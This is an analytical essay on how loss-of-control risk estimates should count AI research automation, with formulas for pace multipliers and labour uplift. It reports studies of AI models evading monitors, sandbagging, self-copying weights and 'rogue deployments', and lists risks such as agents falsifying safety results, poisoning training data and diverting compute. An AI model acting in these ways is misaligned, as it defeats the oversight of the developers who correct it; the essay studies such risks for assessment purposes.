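# How loss-of-control risk estimates should count AI research automation

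## Loss-of-control estimates and why research automation is hard to place in them

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means a state in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A loss-of-control estimate is a judgement, with or without numbers, of how likely that state is for a given AI system or developer over a given period. AI companies base some of their decisions about building and releasing models on these estimates, and some laws now require them. Nobody has yet observed a full loss of control, so estimators have no past cases to count. Instead, they break the event into parts, judge each part, and combine the results. The ability of AI systems to do AI research is hard to place in this procedure.

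Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement among them. Some definitions require that people have no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Two estimators can therefore give different numbers for the same system simply because only one of them counts recoverable episodes.

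### The parts of an estimate

Most estimates have four parts. Capability is what a system can do when it tries. Propensity is how often, and under what conditions, it actually does it. A model may be quite able to break into a computer network and almost never attempt it, or attempt it only when its instructions conflict with some other goal. The third part is the failure of safeguards, meaning the chance that monitoring, access limits and shutdown procedures don't stop the attempt. The last is the size of the harm. Estimators usually multiply:

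Risk = capability × propensity × failure of safeguards × size of harm

The factors are multiplied because the harm requires all of them. A system that is skilled at hacking but never misbehaves causes no loss of control, and neither does one that misbehaves but cannot get past a password. Strictly, the first three factors should be probabilities, each conditional on those before it, since a more capable system is probably also better at evading its monitors. Many estimates drop the last factor and fix the size of the harm by definition, leaving only a likelihood.

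Sources use different terms for these factors. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, sorts its evidence in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to the first three factors. Stix and colleagues grade the size of harm by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to interrupt). Their grades run from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, to human extinction.

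In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through 29 tasks, turned the results into scores for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted how often a model both completed a harmful objective and got past an AI monitor. Across the 13 models, the combined score correlated with this failure rate at 0.84. When they compared individual models on individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57.

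That is decent evidence that the score ranks models sensibly inside a simulation, but the score is not a probability of losing control. In at least one of the published cases, the agent's standing instructions were to put malicious code in a hidden folder, so the test also measures willingness to follow bad instructions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate made by multiplying probabilities this way is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in unintended ways permanently disempower humanity, which is a narrower and worse outcome than loss of control in general. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of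 what gaining power over people would involve. His argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
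| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage above about $1 trillion | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his total to above 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

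He rightly told readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. Low-end and high-end values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that a long chain of premises can mislead. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. They are also reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to make the total too low. As a partial check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

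None of the six premises is about AI systems doing AI research. A system that was superb at scientific research could satisfy the first premise, because such research is listed among the tasks that confer power, but the premise is not about how fast the next system arrives. Carlsmith left the subject out knowingly. He distinguished five dramatic kinds of "take-off", including an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven feedback loops produce explosive growth in capabilities, and recursive self-improvement, in which one system repeatedly upgrades itself. He argued that serious risk can arise without any of them, and he assumed none.

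This was a reasonable choice for his purpose, since it kept a disputed assumption out of the argument. The pace of progress still affects his estimates through his judgement, though a reader cannot easily see how much. He based his 65% for the first premise on forecasts of AI progress that he did not set out. On the fifth premise, he remarked that trillion-dollar damage need not grow into total disempowerment, especially if take-off is slow. Elsewhere he worried that rapid escalation would leave little calendar time between the first alarming incidents and very capable systems.

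Suppose a reader of Carlsmith's report becomes convinced that AI will soon do most AI research. She might raise the fifth premise from 40% to 60% because people will have less time to respond, which brings the total to 7.7%. She might also raise the first premise from 65% to 80% because the systems will arrive sooner, which brings the total to 9.5%. (The 60% and 80% are invented for illustration.) Both changes may be fair, because arriving sooner and leaving less time to respond are different effects. But if the forecasts behind the original 65% already assumed a good deal of AI help with research, she has counted the same fact twice. Double counting, in which one fact raises an estimate through two terms as if it were two facts, is hard to spot when the estimate has no agreed place for research automation.

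### Why research skill is an odd sort of danger

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI research and development, with or without human help. This work includes writing and debugging code for experiments, producing training data, generating hypotheses, and deciding which experiments should get the available computing power. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, defines it slightly differently, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. That definition excludes a coding assistant that slows its users down, an effect found in one study the report cites. A definition based on the work done is better for measuring the speed-up because it doesn't assume that one occurs.

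One participant at that workshop, an employee of a leading AI company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises during training. He could not have made nearly so many by himself. The environments pose no threat when the AI produces them, but a future model will train on them and may become better at dangerous tasks as a result.

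People call the danger from research automation indirect because it makes direct capabilities arrive sooner. Direct capabilities can themselves be used to undermine control. A system with hacking skills can attack the software that monitors it, and a system that deceives well can mislead the people who oversee it. Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automated research raises risk. They say faster progress leaves people less time to notice and respond to new capabilities, which fits the indirect account neatly. They also worry that people understand and oversee the research process less well as AI takes over more of it, which looks much more direct.

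Research skill is hard to place in a loss-of-control estimate largely because the capability term describes what a system can do at a given moment, while research skill mostly affects how fast that capability changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a conceptual model of AI risk without numerical probabilities, at least treats capability as a function of time. It includes a gap G(t), the capability of AI at time t minus the capability of the means of controlling it at the same time. In this model, research automation would change how the gap moves, perhaps by affecting both terms, since AI can also help with safety research.

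The experts also disagree about how large the effect is. According to Toner and colleagues, workshop participants with strong views fell roughly into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Anyone estimating the risk has to choose a form for the calculation before that dispute is settled, and whichever form they choose favours one camp's view.

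### Three treatments and a fourth option

Write C for the capability term. Estimators can list AI research skill inside that term, next to hacking, deception and the rest, as *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants discussed, does in its own list of control-undermining abilities:

C = f(hacking, deception, …, AI research)

Here f is whatever rule the estimator uses to combine the entries, such as taking the average or the highest.

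They can instead take research skill off the list and let it speed up the growth of everything that remains on it:

C(T) = C(0) + m × g × T

In this formula, T is the horizon (the period the estimate covers), g is the rate at which capability would grow without AI help, and m is the pace multiplier (the rate with AI help divided by the rate without it).

Or they can split the estimate into two branches, according to whether research automation sets off a takeoff, a period in which AI-driven research makes progress keep accelerating instead of settling at a faster steady rate:

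Risk = (1 − q) × R(no takeoff) + q × R(takeoff)

The probability of takeoff within the horizon is q, and each R is the risk in its branch. The takeoff term is q × R(takeoff).

The fourth option, which Huang and colleagues take, is to leave research automation out and compute C from the direct capabilities alone. Their capability score covers autonomy, cyber skills, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The omission is a little surprising, because one of their four families of simulated scenarios concerns AI systems that change their own abilities without authorisation. In one of those runs, a model copied a set of model weights and prepared to retrain the copy on harmful data. This is a small piece of AI research, but the score doesn't measure skill at it. Carlsmith's estimate also lacks a term for research automation, though his probabilities may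 already account for it.

An estimate can combine two of these treatments. For example, it can use a pace multiplier for ordinary progress and a separate branch for takeoff, provided the multiplier doesn't already include the takeoff.

### One model today, or one developer over a year

Which treatment makes sense depends on what the estimate is about. Suppose a developer wants to estimate whether a finished model, more or less as it stands, could undermine control over the coming month. Better tools and software around the model might improve it somewhat, but its research skill has little time to make a difference. In the multiplier formula, T is small, so C(T) stays close to C(0) even if m is large. The probability q that a takeoff starts and finishes within the month is also small, unless one is already under way. The multiplier and takeoff-branch treatments therefore both come close to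 the fourth option, and only the list treatment still gives research skill any weight.

An estimate for a developer over a year has to cover systems that don't exist yet, because the developer will train new models during that year, partly with the help of the ones it has. The capability term must represent these future systems, and the estimate depends on how fast they improve. The multiplier and the takeoff branch can both meaningfully affect the result. The list treatment doesn't include T, so an estimator who uses it must decide by hand how many points to give a year's worth of research skill.

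The subject and the period of an estimate can change separately. METR assessed companies instead of single models, studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents in use inside these four firms could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", and plausibly had a motive to. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents that operates on its own without any person's approval or knowledge. The subject here is a developer, but the result covers only February and March 2026. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, which can stand in for a forecast as long as not too much changes between reports. Research automation puts that condition in doubt. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems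 begin operating outside.

The two kinds of estimate are also hard to separate in practice. Companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, so a model may already have helped build its successor by the time anyone publishes its release-day estimate.

At the other extreme, Carlsmith's horizon was almost half a century. The pace of research matters less to his first premise over so long a period, since a system that arrives in 2035 satisfies "by 2070" just as well as one that arrives in 2060. It still matters to his fifth premise, because the outcome there depends partly on how much time people have to respond once things start to go wrong.

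## The case for counting it as one capability among others

Most assessments of dangerous AI systems start from a list of abilities that could help a system do serious harm. The assessor tests the system for each ability and forms a judgement from the results. Much of the appeal of counting AI research automation this way is that the assessor only has to add one entry and one set of tests.

### How a list-based assessment works

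*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, describes an early form of the procedure. It divides the testing in two. Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example through hacking or strong manipulation skills. Alignment evaluations check whether it tends to use its abilities for harm. Both sets of results go into a risk assessment, which developers use in decisions about training, release and security.

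*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most advanced models, asked developers to look for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training. In practice this mostly meant red-teaming, which involves defining an undesirable behaviour and having people try by hand to provoke it. The proposal describes such methods as still in early development.

Some tests have since become more systematic. Huang and colleagues test hacking skill in three stages. A model first answers multiple-choice questions about attacks, then works through practice problems like those in security competitions, and finally writes code to exploit a known weakness in a program. An automatic grader runs that code against the program. The model's hacking score is the average of the three results. An equivalent test for AI research could cover researchers' tasks, such as debugging an experiment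 or deciding which experiments get the available computing power.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each risk from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event and then to a consequence, and treats model capabilities as hazards. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. That path is short, so a high test score is fairly direct evidence of the risk of a particular disaster. Chin also separates first-order effects from the second-order effects that follow from them, and notes that discussions of AI risk often neglect the latter. The indirect danger from research skill is second-order in this sense.

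### Which lists include it

Assessors disagree about whether AI research skill belongs on a list of properties that could contribute to loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence in 19 studies for eight such properties, and AI research is not one of them. Its list appears below with three others, including one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

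| List | Entries | AI research included? |
|---|---|---|
| The Singapore Consensus, as updated in 2026 | Autonomous action and planning, evading oversight, persuasion, acquiring money and computing power, cyber attacks, AI research and development | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues | Agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training signal), self-preservation, situational awareness, strategic deception | No |
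| Huang and colleagues, capability score only | Autonomy, cyber skills, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, as Chin reports it | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, advanced autonomous behaviour | Not as a separate entry |

The omissions mostly result from how people built the lists. Huang and colleagues picked domains that company safety frameworks consistently identify as direct routes to severe harm, so an indirect capability was unlikely to be included. Their three entries are also nearly the same as the Frontier Model Forum's. Uuk and colleagues drew their eight properties from published accounts of how a power-seeking system might resist its developers. Those accounts describe a system that already exists, so how quickly the next one arrives has no obvious role in them.

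Research and development does come up once in their review, as an example of dangerous work. All three studies they used as evidence on agency acknowledge a gap between completing programming tasks alone and doing such work alone. So a good result on a test of agency does not show that a system can do AI research, and an assessor will have to test for that separately.

Stix and colleagues object, more basically, that researchers have not agreed on what such a list should contain. They compared the capabilities named alongside two prominent definitions of loss of control, in the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code of practice. Both sets include AI research and development, deception, situational awareness, and the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously. The sets otherwise differ, and several of the code's entries, such as seeking power, are behaviours rather than capabilities.

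Researchers can agree that a capability belongs on the list and still disagree about what it covers. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers who accept autonomous replication and adaptation as a danger still dispute whether a system must be able to copy itself to pose that danger. Researchers at Google DeepMind first grouped deceptive alignment with deception and persuasion, and later treated it separately. There are also no agreed thresholds at which capabilities start to threaten control. Several companies have set thresholds for AI research skill, but they use different measures and do not define the thresholds in terms of loss of control. Stix and colleagues add that thresholds for single capabilities are unlikely to catch a system that becomes dangerous through a combination of capabilities.

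Two assessors could both list situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and come away with opposite impressions of it. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", partly because the methodologically strongest study they reviewed found against it. Huang and colleagues gave the models they tested an average score of 0.71 for it, one of the highest in their set. Their models were mostly newer, which may explain some of the difference. Their tests also differed, asking models to recognise which stage of development they were in and whether a monitoring script was present, which is only part of what the term covers.

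The complaint applies to every entry, so it is not a reason to leave out research skill in particular. A threshold does seem harder to set for research, though. An assessor can at least describe the security system that a hacking model would have to defeat, whereas how much research skill is too much depends on what people build with it, how quickly, and how well they control the result.

### Why an assessor would list it

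If research automation is one entry in a list of capabilities, the assessor can test a model that already exists, rerun the tests on the next model, and see how much has changed. Separate scores also reveal differences that a single index hides. In Huang and colleagues' results, every model scored between 0.58 and 0.74 on weapons-related knowledge, while autonomy and hacking skill varied far more. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, knew roughly as much about weapons as the others but was much worse at acting on its own. Research skill might follow the same pattern, with many models able to discuss experiments well and only a few able to run them, and assessors would need a separate test to find out.

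Listing AI research automation as one capability among others also helps people who prefer one of the other treatments. Anyone estimating how much AI speeds up research needs evidence of what current systems can do in research, and the test for a list entry provides some of it.

An entry can also help in choosing a safeguard. Huang and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which at first failed in 32% of their simulated cases. They retrained it only against the undesirable motives on which it had scored above 0.3, and the failure rate fell to 25%. Retraining against all five motives gave the same reduction but lowered the model's average score on five benchmarks of general ability from 86.2 to 83.5, compared with 85.7 after the targeted retraining. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was most prone to, the failure rate fell to 22%.

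This is decent evidence that breaking risk into entries helps people decide what to fix, though it comes from one model in simulation and concerns motives and evasion. Huang and colleagues did not try to reduce the capabilities themselves, because the same abilities make the model useful. Developers are even less likely to train away research skill, since many of them want it badly.

A safeguard for research skill would therefore have to limit what a system may do with that skill. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, and they class AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside critical infrastructure and the military. An agent with a high research score might be allowed to run small experiments but not to start a large training run or edit the software that monitors it.

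The last argument for listing is that it needs no forecast. The multiplier treatment requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up progress, and the takeoff branch requires a probability of takeoff. Toner and colleagues found at their workshop that experts disagree strongly about both. Those experts could still agree on how many research tasks a model completed last week. Uuk and colleagues defend their own method on similar grounds. They argue that exact probabilities for loss of control would be hard to justify, but that judging the quality of the evidence is feasible.

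This works for the test score but is much less convincing for the estimate. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of research tasks. To turn that into a contribution to the capability term, the assessor has to decide how worrying 60% is, which depends largely on what such a model will help to build over the period in question. An assessor who gives research the same weight as hacking is also making a forecast, probably without noticing.

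### Why an assessor would leave it out

If an estimate is about whether the present model could undermine control, the argument for omission is that the model's research skill matters mainly through later models, which will have their own assessments. If a later model is better at hacking, its own hacking score will reflect that. If the assessor also raises the present model's estimate because of its research skill, the later model's hacking adds to both estimates, and anyone who combines them counts it twice.

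If AI research automation is left off the list, every remaining entry also describes something the model could itself do against its overseers, so a high score has a clear meaning. Some research skills can be used directly to undermine human control, and an assessor can cover those under entries such as autonomy.

Huang and colleagues' overall score closely tracked failures in simulation without a research entry, which gives some support for omitting one. But the simulation could hardly have shown that one was needed, because each case ran a fixed model through one task and the model had no successors for its research skill to improve.

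The closest thing to a test is the family of cases in which a model tries to change its own abilities without authorisation. The correlation between score and failure rate was 0.51 in this family, compared with 0.55, 0.62 and 0.64 in the other three. A missing research entry might explain the weaker correlation, but each figure is based on only 65 pairs of model and scenario, so differences this small could easily be chance.

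### Whether reassessment can keep up

The case for omission depends on somebody assessing the next model before it can do much harm. That is reasonable to expect when a product changes slowly, but doubtful when it changes quickly.

Uuk and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2025, covering systems available up to the middle of that year. When their review appeared in 2026, those systems were, by their own account, a generation behind the most advanced ones. They warn that assessments of this kind may systematically lag, and that weak evidence about current systems places no limit on what more capable systems might do.

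A literature review is unusually slow, however, because it has to wait for other people's studies. A developer can test its own model much faster, and *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends testing during training, which would shorten the delay further. Testing then would also come before any internal research use, which a release-day assessment misses.

The gap between models matters as much as the speed of testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer puts a new model into internal use every 26 weeks and then takes six weeks to test it. The results describe the newest model for 20 weeks out of 26. If AI help shortens the gap to eight weeks while testing still takes six, the results describe the newest model for only two weeks out of eight, and for the other six the developer relies on a model whose assessment is unfinished. AI may also speed up testing, which would reduce the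 effect.

The main weakness in the case for omitting AI research automation is that it relies on a steady interval between models, and this capability is the one most likely to shorten that interval. Omitting it therefore becomes less safe as models get better at research. An assessor can still omit it for a finished model over a short horizon, but should then say how soon the next assessment is due and what would bring it forward. One sensible trigger would be a jump in research skill, which the developer can detect only by testing for it.

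Reassessment also depends on the next test being accurate. Huang and colleagues found that models were generally good at recognising their circumstances but scored only 0.18 on average for deliberately underperforming in tests. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but less so about later ones, which may be better at noticing tests and hiding what they can do.

### Combining the entries

An assessor who lists research skill as one capability still has to combine it with the others, and the usual methods for doing this treat a new entry in very different ways.

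The most common choice is an average, and Huang and colleagues average the entries within each factor. If they added research skill as a fourth capability, a model whose research score was below its average on the other three would get lower scores for capability and loss of control. It would look safer than if nobody had tested its research skill. A model that was very good at research would get a higher capability score, but only by a quarter of the difference between its research score and its previous average. Weights can change these amounts, but the assessor has to justify the weights.

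Taking the maximum avoids the first problem, since an extra entry can never lower the result. But research skill would then make no difference until it became the model's highest score, when it alone would determine the capability term. A single high score can also hide low ones. Every model that Huang and colleagues tested scored at least 0.58 on weapons-related knowledge, so none could score below 0.58 for capability, however poor it was at acting on that knowledge.

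Multiplication is the worst fit. If each entry is a probability, another factor can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. Carlsmith's warning about long chains of premises applies here too. Multiplying by research skill would also imply that loss of control cannot happen without it, which is false for many of the scenarios people worry about. For example, a system could break into its own monitoring software without knowing how to train a neural network.

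Someone who regards the entries as separate routes to disaster might instead estimate the chance that at least one succeeds. Adding an entry can then only raise the estimate. This method suits hacking and persuasion fairly well, because either might work without the other. Research skill fits badly because it mainly improves the other routes, so counting it as another route risks double counting.

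Uuk and colleagues decline to produce a combined estimate. The accounts they draw on treat the eight properties as necessary for loss of control but don't show that all eight together would be enough, and they write that "no validated model specifies how they combine". Their headline judgement that loss of control is "weakly plausible" only summarises the separate ratings, none of which was higher, and in practice it behaves rather like a maximum of them. Adding AI research as a ninth entry would probably not change the headline unless the evidence for it were stronger than the evidence for any of the other eight.

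This is honest, but it leaves a decision-maker with a page of separate ratings. A validated rule for combining them would need some independent outcome to check the estimates against. Huang and colleagues could use their simulated cases as a partial substitute to find out whether hacking deserves more weight than autonomy. The same method would not reveal the right weight for research skill, because research skill would have its largest effects in models that nobody has trained yet. Any weight an assessor chooses for it will depend on how much sooner they think those models will arrive as a result.

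## The case for counting it as a multiplier on the pace of other capabilities

Under the multiplier treatment, the estimator assigns a number to how much AI help speeds up progress, then uses it to project how fast hacking, deception and the other direct capabilities will improve over the estimate's time horizon.

People who worry about research automation often describe the danger as faster AI progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the speed-up "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) adds that there is less time to check the safety of each new model before it helps to build the next.

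METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies, similarly describes the risk that automated research could make AI capabilities, "including other capabilities of concern", grow or spread faster than people can put oversight and safeguards in place. Of the companies surveyed, Meta came closest to treating automated research as a multiplier. It did not class automated research as a threat in its own right, but asked its evaluators to take into account that it might enhance a model's other abilities.

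### Risks from the process and risks from speed

Some dangers of research automation don't come from speed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a two-day workshop of 20 experts, divides the risks into two interrelated types.

One type of risk comes from automating the research process. Agents that do most of a company's research could falsify the results of safety experiments, plant dangerous knowledge or goals in synthetic training data, or fail to report harmful behaviour in models they are meant to evaluate. They could also divert computing power from experiments to their own projects. These risks come from the agents' position inside the company and would exist even if research went no faster.

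The other type comes from rapid improvement. Clymer and colleagues describe an adaptation lag, in which safety measures and governments fall behind quickly changing capabilities. When they wrote, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release, so gains inside a company could catch governments off guard. They also worry about proliferation, because a model that is stolen or copies itself out of the company could keep improving, and thieves could build on it without talented researchers of their own.

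A pace multiplier fits adaptation lag well. It only partly covers proliferation, because thieves would progress at their own pace and would need a separate multiplier. It doesn't cover the process risks at all, so an estimator who uses it still has to count those elsewhere, probably under propensity and safeguard failure, or the estimate will be too low.

### What to multiply

The pace multiplier, m, applies to the rate of progress. Suppose a developer's best model scores 50 on some measure of hacking skill, and the score would rise by 10 points a year without AI help. If AI help doubles the pace, the score a year from now is 70 instead of 60. Doubling the score itself would give 100 immediately, before the developer had trained anything new, but the multiplier should make no difference at a horizon of zero.

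The multiplier should apply to the pace of capability progress rather than to the probability of harm, even though that probability is what the estimator wants. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some model crosses a dangerous capability threshold within a year. Doubling it gives 120%, which is not a probability. The mistake is easier to miss when the probability is small, because going from 5% to 10% looks sensible.

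The estimator can avoid this by applying the multiplier to time. At double the pace, a developer covers in one year the ground that would otherwise have taken two. Write P(T) for the chance of crossing the threshold within T years at the unaided pace. Then, if m stays constant:

Chance of crossing within T years with AI help = P(m × T)

If the unaided forecast is 60% within one year and 80% within two, the estimate for one year at double pace is 80%. If the unaided forecast is 5% within one year and 20% within two, the estimate is 20%, four times the original figure although the pace only doubled. The estimate can never exceed 100%, because it is always the original forecast's value for a later date.

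Losing control takes time and opportunity as well as crossing a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of losing control is 1% a year today and climbs by two percentage points a year as models improve. The total risk over the next year is then about 2%. At double the pace, the chance climbs by four points a year and the total is about 3%. Doubling the pace raises the risk by half, because the developer reaches more dangerous models sooner but spends less time at each stage.

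In other cases the effect is much larger. If the danger begins only at a threshold 18 months away, the coming year carries no risk at the unaided pace. At double the pace, the developer crosses the threshold after nine months, which leaves three months of exposure. So no fixed rule converts m into a factor on risk. Both examples assume that safeguards at each level of capability are as good as they would have been with more time, which depends on whether safety work speeds up too.

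METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) provides a little evidence about how forecasters connect the pace of AI progress with harm. METR notes that some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. In a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI experts and ten superforecasters (people with very strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chances of four extreme events. They then estimated them again assuming that AI progress ran at three or ten times its usual rate.

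Experts and superforecasters both tended to give higher probabilities when they assumed faster progress, according to a Japanese trade-press account, @IT's *AI開発が“壊滅的な結末”につながる可能性は？* (2025). But the groups' estimates remained far apart under that assumption. For a global crisis on the scale of COVID-19 caused by AI, the experts' median was 18.5% and the superforecasters' was 0.3%. The sample was tiny, at eighteen people, but because the groups still disagreed widely when they assumed the same pace, most of their disagreement was probably about how capability turns into harm. Estimating the multiplier m correctly would not resolve that disagreement.

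### From labour uplift to pace

To estimate m, we need to know how much AI helps researchers and how much researchers contribute to progress. The first quantity is the labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output for the same hours of work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a claim about one of Anthropic's models, suggests that an uplift of four would leave the company as well off as if its technical staff had no such help but could work four hours in every hour without getting tired.

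Testing whether a model can do research alone is a poor way to estimate the multiplier. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that companies can get large gains by speeding up their existing researchers. AI can write code from instructions, run experiments and fix small faults, check for suspicious logic, and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. A model that fails at independent research may do all of these well, so its research score in a list-based assessment could be low while the uplift is already substantial.

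The next step uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

Growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of training compute

If software efficiency and training compute each double once a year, effective compute doubles twice a year, with each source contributing one of the two doublings.

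AI labour directly speeds up only the software half, and does so less than one for one. Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments use computing power. If their output doubles while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, they'll have twice as many ideas to try and no more capacity for trying them. Economists often represent this kind of dependence with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input is raised to a fixed power and the results are multiplied:

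Pace of software progress = (labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1−a)

With an exponent a of one half, labour and experiments matter equally, and doubling labour multiplies the pace of software progress by the square root of two, about 1.4. In the example, software efficiency then doubles 1.4 times a year while training compute still doubles once. The total rises from two doublings a year to 2.4, so overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast.

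For a labour uplift u and a software share s, the general formula is:

m = s × u^a + (1 − s)

The table gives its results when s and a are both one half.

| Labour uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 |

These effects are small for such large uplifts. Clymer and colleagues say that agents have automated most of a company's research once giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half the company's software engineers and researchers. That corresponds to a labour uplift of about two, which raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.2 in the table. A company could therefore face all the process risks of heavy automation while its capabilities grow only slightly faster. They set a separate and probably higher threshold for dangerous acceleration, which requires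 that agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and the help of a handful of people. They accept that AI may never cross this threshold.

The table also shows that m rises smoothly, so the estimator can count research skill before research is fully automated. In a May review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The workshop participants whose views Toner and colleagues summarised also treated automation as a matter of degree, with more automation bringing more risk.

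The same dilution occurs within a researcher's job, because writing code is only part of it. Kwa (2026), giving his own opinion in a note for METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of eight, about 2.8. Under the table's assumptions, that makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That estimate may be too high, since Kwa warns that AI tends to write longer code and that some of the extra code may be barely useful. But AI probably does help with other parts of the job, which would raise the estimate.

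This dilution helps a cautious estimator because measurements of labour uplift are rough, and their errors shrink when uplift is converted to m. If the true uplift could be anywhere between four and nine, m lies between 1.5 and 2.

### Working back from a doubling

Running the calculation backwards makes errors grow. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) does this to find how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found capabilities at Anthropic improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. She works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

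She begins with the split between software and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth, so it must progress more than twice as fast, which Cotra estimates as 2.5 to 3 times. In the formula above, the figure is 3 if software provides half of baseline progress and 2.5 if it provides two-thirds. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

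Next she treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, as the table does. The labour uplift is then the square of the software progress multiplier, or roughly four to nine.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies kept pace by hiring and by buying more computing power. Hiring has not sped up much, so the help from AI must keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

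She notes that ten is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff informally report. That is some support, but such self-reports have been badly wrong before. Kwa recalls a METR trial in which developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Squaring also magnifies any error in the previous step, which is why a range of two to three became four to nine.

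A tenfold uplift is also more than a company would get from ten times the staff. Cotra points out that ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one, and she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

Kwa's figures differ from Cotra's mostly because the two are doubling different things. Kwa doubles the speed of research and finds that this takes an uplift of only about 3.5, using a formula suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. Cotra doubles the growth of effective compute, much of which comes from larger training runs. If Cotra used Greenblatt's exponent, making software progress three times as fast would take an uplift of about 7.4 instead of nine. Setting m to two for Kwa's uplift of 3.5 would overstate the pace, since the formula with equal shares gives 1.5.

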